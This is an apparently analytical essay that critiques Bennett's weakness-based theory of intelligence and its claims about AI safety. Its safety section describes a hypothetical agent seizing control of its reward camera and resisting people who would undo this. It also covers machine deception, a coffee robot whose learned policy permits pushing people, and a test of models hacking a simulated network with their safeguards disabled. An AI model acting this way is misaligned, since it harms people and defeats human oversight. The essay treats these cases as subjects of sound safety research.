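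Bennett wants to replace AIXI with two ideal agents that maximise weakness. BAGI does this for a given body, while UNAGI does it across different bodies. According to *The Wrong Razor*, choosing the weakest correct policy gives the best expected result if unseen requirements are exchangeable, meaning that swapping one for another doesn't change the probabilities. A learner then has no reason to expect any one requirement more than another.

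Bennett works out a specific case in the August 2026 paper. In each new situation, chance picks a set of required outputs, and every non-empty set is equally likely. A policy is compatible if it permits all the required outputs. With n possible outputs, of which the policy permits a_c in situation c, the probability is:

$$P(\text{compatible}) = \prod_{c} \frac{2^{a_c} - 1}{2^{n} - 1}$$

With one new situation and three possible outputs, a policy that permits two of them has a 3/7 probability of being compatible, and a policy that permits all three is certain to be. Extra outputs never count against a policy here or in Bennett's 2023 proof. Bennett acknowledges this, and says that a test of exact correctness would also have to specify which outputs are forbidden.

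The result also depends on how the requirements are randomly drawn. Bennett notes that drawing them from a single pool can reverse the order of the policies. In an invented example, three new situations have eight possible outputs each. Policy A permits all eight outputs in the first situation and one in each of the others, while Policy B permits three in every situation. If the requirements are drawn separately for each situation, B is more likely to be compatible, by 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 to 255 × 1 × 1 = 255. If they are instead drawn from one pool of all 24 pairs of situation and output, with every non-empty set equally likely, A is about twice as likely to be compatible because it permits ten pairs and B nine, although B is the weaker policy. Neither method favours any particular output, so having no reason to favour one doesn't settle which policy is better.

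*The Wrong Razor* also covers what an agent loses by forgetting. An agent stores its experience in some representation, M, which may leave out distinctions that matter later. Bennett's result is that the agent's average regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible result, can't go below a "forgetting cost", K_ρ(M). (This K is not Kolmogorov complexity.) Under one particular prior, which treats requirements as independent, the best policy based on M generalises with this probability:

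$$P(\text{generalises}) = e^{-K_\rho(M)}$$

A cost of 0 makes success certain, a cost of 1 reduces the chance to 37%, and a cost of 2 reduces it to 14%.

### Reference machines and vocabularies

The standard defence of AIXI is to use a natural universal machine. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, but proved that the ranking he wanted does not exist.

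Another idea is to require short translation programs between the chosen machine and some reference machine. But someone then has to choose the reference machine, as Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), points out. Short translations may not keep out the dogmatic prior either. In the earlier example, the translation took seven bits in one direction, and for a rule as simple as "do nothing" it could be fairly short in the other. In the April 2026 version of *The Wrong Razor*, Bennett responds to the defence by arguing that the ranking of agents that act depends on the machine even when the machine is natural.

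A similar objection applies to weakness, which depends on the vocabulary. The earlier invented example comparing length with weakness had five states and six facts. Its weakest correct policy was {r, s}, with a weakness of 5 against 4 for {q}. If we add a seventh fact, z, that is true in the first and third states, the same policies are still correct, but {q} now has a weakness of 8 and {r, s} only 7. The learner would now choose {q}, even though the world and the meaning of both policies are the same.

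Bennett says that weakness "survives every recoding", which is true only of recodings that don't change the vocabulary. For example, rescaling a neural network's weights in a way that preserves its predictions also preserves its weakness. But Bennett also writes that changing the language changes the value of weakness, so any comparison needs one fixed language. Kolmogorov complexity is just as stable once the machine is fixed.

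Bennett answers that the body supplies the vocabulary. The facts are the distinctions that a body can physically make, and the laws of nature determine which of them can be true together. This vocabulary has a basis in the world that a reference machine lacks, because an engineer can examine a device and see which states it distinguishes. UNAGI goes further by comparing bodies.

But the same computer can be described in terms of voltages, bits or files, and Bennett allows any set of facts to define an abstraction layer, so someone still has to choose one. In one of the August 2026 experiments, a neural network produced points in a continuous space. Bennett counted twelve possible outputs, each covering the points within a distance of 0.64 from a central one, and a different distance could have given a different weakness. A language model typically gives every possible next word at least a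 tiny probability. Without a cut-off, all such models permit every output and are equally weak.

With Solomonoff's method, a poor choice of machine can cause only a limited number of prediction errors. No similar limit applies to a change of vocabulary, because each new fact can double the weakness of one policy and leave another's unchanged.

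## What Bennett says follows for AI safety and alignment

At the end of the 2024 paper on computational dualism, Bennett writes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, "will be safer, but more limited, than has been theorised". Bennett argues from an upper bound on intelligence that no physical machine can reach. Other papers address how a machine could understand what people want, and how much freedom the parts of a system should have.

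### An upper bound that no machine can reach

Some vocabularies allow weaker correct policies than others. Bennett measures this with a quantity called utility:

$$\epsilon(\gamma) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi_\gamma} \left( |E_\pi| - |O_\gamma| \right)$$

Here γ is a task, Π is the set of its correct policies, |E| is a policy's weakness and |O| is the number of correct outputs. In the earlier example with six facts, the weakest correct policy had a weakness of 5 and the task had one correct output, so the utility is 4. A utility of zero means all correct policies are equally weak, so choosing the weakest brings no advantage. Bennett expects utility to vary by task. For instance, making a person more intelligent probably wouldn't improve their driving.

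The most intelligent possible system would have the vocabulary with the highest utility for its task and use the weakest correct policy in that vocabulary. Bennett argues that utility peaks when the vocabulary contains every possible fact. Real bodies have finite vocabularies, and a very large vocabulary could make a task too hard to compute, so real systems stay below this upper limit on intelligence.

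Utility may not reliably measure how far below it they are. Adding the seventh fact, z, to the same example raises the weakest policy's weakness to 8 and the number of correct outputs to two, one with z and one without, so the utility rises from 4 to 6. But the original six facts already distinguished all five states, so adding z doesn't help the learner tell them apart. Bennett accepts that, beyond some point, utility can rise without changing which policies are correct and weakest.

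Even a sound upper bound would not show how machines compare with people, because human brains are finite too. The physical limit on information that Bennett relies on grows with a system's size and energy, so it is higher for a data centre than for a brain. A finite vocabulary can also form a very large number of statements. If 300 facts can all be true together, they form 2³⁰⁰ statements, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

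The step from "more limited" to "safer" has another gap, because a machine far below the best possible can still do harm. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested two OpenAI models on a simulated company network. Both broke into it without help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, since the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards. The result is consistent with Bennett's upper bound, but it shows that the bound offers little protection.

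### Does the case for AI risk depend on AIXI?

Bennett calls earlier research on the risks of AGI rigorous but says it rests on computational dualism. Bennett cites one example, *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne imagine a box that displays a number showing how well things are going in the world. A camera reads the number and sends it to an AI agent as a reward. Two explanations fit all the agent's past rewards. The reward could be the number on the box, or it could be whatever number the camera sees. A capable agent has a reason to find out which is right, perhaps by holding a high number on a piece of paper in front of the camera. If the reward follows the paper, the agent can get more reward by controlling the camera than by improving the world. It then has a reason to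 stop people from taking that control away, and to keep using resources to make its position more secure.

This argument depends on the agent thinking of both explanations, planning well and having no strong initial bias towards the one its designers intended. It doesn't depend on AIXI's preference for short programs. Choosing by weakness would not supply a bias towards the intended explanation, because both explanations fit the examples and which is weaker depends on the vocabulary.

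The argument doesn't depend on the mind being only software either. The box, the camera and the paper are physical objects, and the danger comes from the agent's ability to interfere with them. If the mind is part of the world, as Bennett believes, the machinery that delivers its rewards is within its reach too. An AIXI with a badly chosen universal machine might never try the paper, but only because its starting assumptions had made it incompetent, and Cohen, Hutter and Osborne are concerned with competent agents.

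### Intelligence and goals

Many arguments about AI risk also use the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. *General purpose intelligence* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with formalising the thesis, and defends it against people who assume that a sufficiently smart AI would work out the right morality for itself.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* (Bennett, 2025) argues against a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, on which intelligence and goals are independent. The proof in Bennett's thesis first shows that intelligence depends on the body. For any goal, it is possible to build hardware that achieves it whatever software is running, and any software can be made to fail by the hardware it runs on. Second, a particular body running particular software has a fixed behaviour, which achieves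 only some goals, so the body favours some goals over others.

With three possible behaviours, for example, there are eight ways to label the three as successes or failures. If each labelling is a goal, any one behaviour achieves four of the eight. This establishes a link between bodies and goals, but a weak one, because every behaviour achieves the same number.

Bostrom's version still holds, because it is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Height and weight are related in people, yet a tall person can be light. A programmer could make a strong chess program play to lose by reversing its scoring of positions, and its search would be just as skilful on the same computer. Bennett's proof does not imply that more intelligent machines will favour goals that are good for people.

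"Goal" also means different things in Bennett's proof and in the orthogonality thesis. In the proof, the environment sets the goal, and the environment includes the people who judge the result. The orthogonality thesis concerns what the machine itself is trying to achieve. In a 2025 survey of AGI, Bennett treats a system's purpose as what it does. On that view, a trading program that steadily loses its owner's money has losing money as its purpose. Bennett can still say that the program's policy is incorrect for the owner's task, but this mismatch is what worries safety researchers.

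### Shared experience and human intent

Bennett's first publication, *Philosophical Specification of Empathetic Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2022), written with Yoshihiro Maruyama, starts from the problem that people disagree about ethics and leave many of their rules unspoken. A machine would have to infer the rules from examples. Bennett and Maruyama propose "mirror symbols", which a machine would use both when it does something and when it sees someone else do the same thing. Its own experience would then help it understand the other person's.

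Bennett's thesis gives a reason to expect animals to assume that others want what they themselves want. Learning uses energy, and members of a species have similar needs, so it is efficient to start with that assumption and then correct it. People tend to overestimate how many others agree with them. The same assumption could mislead a machine that has never been hungry or in pain.

The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why humans have found no sign of aliens in such a large universe. In *Compression, the Fermi Paradox and Artificial Super-Intelligence* (2022), Bennett suggests that people might not recognise an alien signal, because highly compressed messages look like random noise and aliens could have motives that people would never think of. An AGI could be just as hard to understand, so Bennett concludes that communicating with one and controlling it might require giving it human-like experiences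 and motives, and even deliberately impairing its thinking.

This is a much less reassuring picture than "safer, but more limited". Part of it depends on the idea that better predictors compress more, which Bennett has since rejected as a general rule. Bennett keeps the part about motives in the thesis, and says there that people fail to notice an intelligence when its behaviour makes no sense in terms of anything that matters to them, or when their bodies can't register it.

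The third paper, *On the Computation of Meaning, Language Models and Incomprehensible Horrors* (2023), uses the philosopher Paul Grice's account of meaning, in which a speaker means something by intending the listener to believe it, partly because the listener recognises that intention. To tell Bob something, Alice has to predict how he will interpret her words, which requires predicting what he thinks she is thinking. Bob has to work backwards from her words to her intention. Bennett's formal version adds that the two must be able to affect each other and must have similar experiences and preferences. Bennett concludes that the language models of 2023 did not understand or mean things as people do, and proposes simulating human feelings in future ones.

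Similar preferences surely help, but the case for requiring them is weaker. A doctor can predict how a patient who fears needles will react, and understand what the patient is asking for, without sharing the fear. Similarly, a machine might learn a good deal about human intentions from human writing without sharing human preferences.

A machine that understands people could still be disobedient or dishonest. Bennett points out in his thesis that the predictions Alice uses to explain herself to Bob would also help her deceive him. He argues that deception stops being worthwhile when two parties meet repeatedly and can predict each other accurately, because they can then seem cooperative only by being cooperative. This may hold between equals, but the argument doesn't apply if a machine predicts people much better than they predict it.

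### The weakest reading of a wish

Suppose a machine learns what people want from a few examples, and chooses the weakest policy that fits them. In an invented example of what could go wrong, a robot fetches coffee along a corridor. Its vocabulary has five facts: the corridor is empty (e), there are people in it (p), the coffee arrives (c), nobody gets pushed (n) and somebody gets pushed (h). The facts e and p cannot both be true, nor can n and h, and nobody can get pushed in an empty corridor.

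The robot's only example has the input {e, n} and the correct output {e, n, c}. Four policies are correct:

| Policy | Weakness | What it permits when there are people in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| {c} | 8 | Delivering the coffee, with or without pushing |
| {c, n} | 3 | Delivering the coffee without pushing |
| {c, e} | 2 | Nothing |
| {c, e, n} | 1 | Nothing |

The weakest policy is {c}, which lets the robot push people out of the way. The owner wanted {c, n}, but an example from an empty corridor couldn't show this. Choosing the shortest policy gives the same result, so the problem isn't specific to choosing the weakest. The strongest policy is safe here but useless, because it permits nothing when anyone is around.

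Bennett's guarantee doesn't help with this problem. It relies on Bennett and colleagues' explicit assumption that every set of additional correct outputs is equally likely, but human wishes are far more regular than that. People object to being pushed in almost every corridor, and a learner that knew this could rule out {c} before seeing any example with people in it. The proof also never counts extra outputs against a policy, and those outputs may matter most for a robot around people.

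More examples would help if they covered situations where the policies differ. The robot could also ask before acting whenever two correct policies called for different actions. Neither remedy follows from Bennett's razor, which leaves open whatever the examples do not rule out.

### The Law of the Stack

Bennett also advises designers to constrain systems as little as possible. *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2024) describes both living things and computers as stacks of layers. Cells make up organs and organs make up an organism, while a language model runs on a software library, which runs on a chip. In most AI systems, only the model learns and the layers underneath stay fixed. In animals, cells and organs adapt too. Bennett calls this delegation, and argues that it lets animals learn from less data and with less energy. The comparison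 is only with today's dominant AI systems.

The formal result is the Law of the Stack. Each statement in the extension of a lower layer's policy supplies a fact for the layer above, although statements that are true in the same states supply the same fact. A lower policy with a weakness of 4 therefore gives the upper layer at most four facts, which can form at most 2⁴ = 16 statements. In general:

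$$\epsilon(\gamma_{i+1}) + |O_{\gamma_{i+1}}| \le 2^{|E_{\pi_i}|}$$

The left side is the weakness of the weakest correct policy in the upper layer, and the exponent on the right is the weakness of the policy in the layer below. A very restrictive lower layer therefore tightly limits how weak a correct policy in the upper layer can be.

Bennett goes further and says that raising the upper layer's utility requires a weaker policy below. The inequality doesn't imply this. Suppose a lower policy can be extended with either or both of two compatible facts. Its weakness is 4, and the upper layer can have all 16 statements. If the policy can instead be extended with any one of three mutually exclusive facts, its weakness is still 4, but the upper layer has only eight statements. Switching from the second policy to the first therefore gives the upper layer more statements without making the lower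 policy weaker.

The law is also about how much a lower layer permits, not whether that layer adapts. An ordinary processor never redesigns itself, but it can run an enormous range of programs. To show that fixed hardware holds AI back, Bennett would need to show that the processor's limits are the ones that matter.

One of Bennett's examples of delegation comes from peacekeeping in Bosnia in the 1990s. A Nordic force called Nordbat 2 gave its junior officers wide freedom to decide how to carry out the mission, and it prevented massacres. A Dutch force that took detailed direction from its government did not intervene, and a massacre followed. We can't tell from two cases whether delegation or some other difference between the forces explains the outcomes, and the paper presents its examples as aids to intuition, not proof.

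### Cancer and the limits of control

Delegation only works if the parts can still act together. In Bennett's theory, a group has a collective identity if at least one policy is correct for every member. Suppose policies 1 and 2 are correct for cells A and B, while policies 2 and 3 are correct for cell C. The three cells have a collective identity because they share policy 2. If a new rule from above forbids policy 2, A and B still share policy 1, but C has only policy 3 and no longer shares a policy with them.

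Bennett compares C to a cancer cell. He draws on biologists, including Michael Levin, who describe cancer as a breakdown in the signals that tie a cell to the rest of the body. A cell that loses those signals can return to more primitive behaviour. The 2024 paper applies "cancer-like" to companies, societies and groups of AI agents only as an analogy.

In the thesis, Bennett concludes from this that designers should impose only the constraints a system needs, let the lower layers adapt as much as possible, and adjust the institutions around an AI as well as the AI itself. He calls this "scale-free" alignment because the same advice is meant to apply at every level. He also suggests measuring when language-model agents start to lose their individual or shared identity, and correcting them in a similar way to racing games, which often slow the leader and help the players behind so that the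 race stays close.

The example with three cells also shows why looser control can fail. Before the new rule, A could have chosen policy 1 and C policy 3, even though policy 2 was available to both. Freedom allows the parts to share a policy but doesn't ensure that they will. Bennett recognises that a system under too little control won't do what its owner wants, and says that human societies need something like a police force. But the advice to use the weakest sufficient constraints doesn't solve the hardest part of alignment, finding out which constraints are sufficient.

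### Language models and novelty

Bennett also expects AI to be limited in the 2025 survey, where he counts the fear of a machine like Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, among the speculation and hype around AGI. He argues that "scale-maxed approximations", systems such as GPT-4 that improve mainly through more data and computing power, "struggle with novelty and always will", because novel things by definition have few examples to learn from.

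AI has since done many new things. In "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes OpenAI's AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how well efficient algorithms can find approximate solutions. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction. OpenAI also proved that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory. No system could have been trained on examples of these proofs, because none existed. A shortage of examples is therefore no reason to expect AI in general to fail at new problems.

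The proofs don't settle Bennett's narrower claim about approximation alone. The survey classes OpenAI's o3 as a hybrid, because it combines a neural network's approximations with step-by-step reasoning, and predicts that AGI will need such combinations. By that standard, a system that reasons its way to a proof is probably a hybrid too. But hybrids like o3 are built on large language models, so GPT-4's limits were a poor guide to what its successors could do.

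Bennett's complaint about efficiency also holds, because solving an open problem doesn't show that a system learned from little data or used little energy. The survey concedes that scale "will eventually work".
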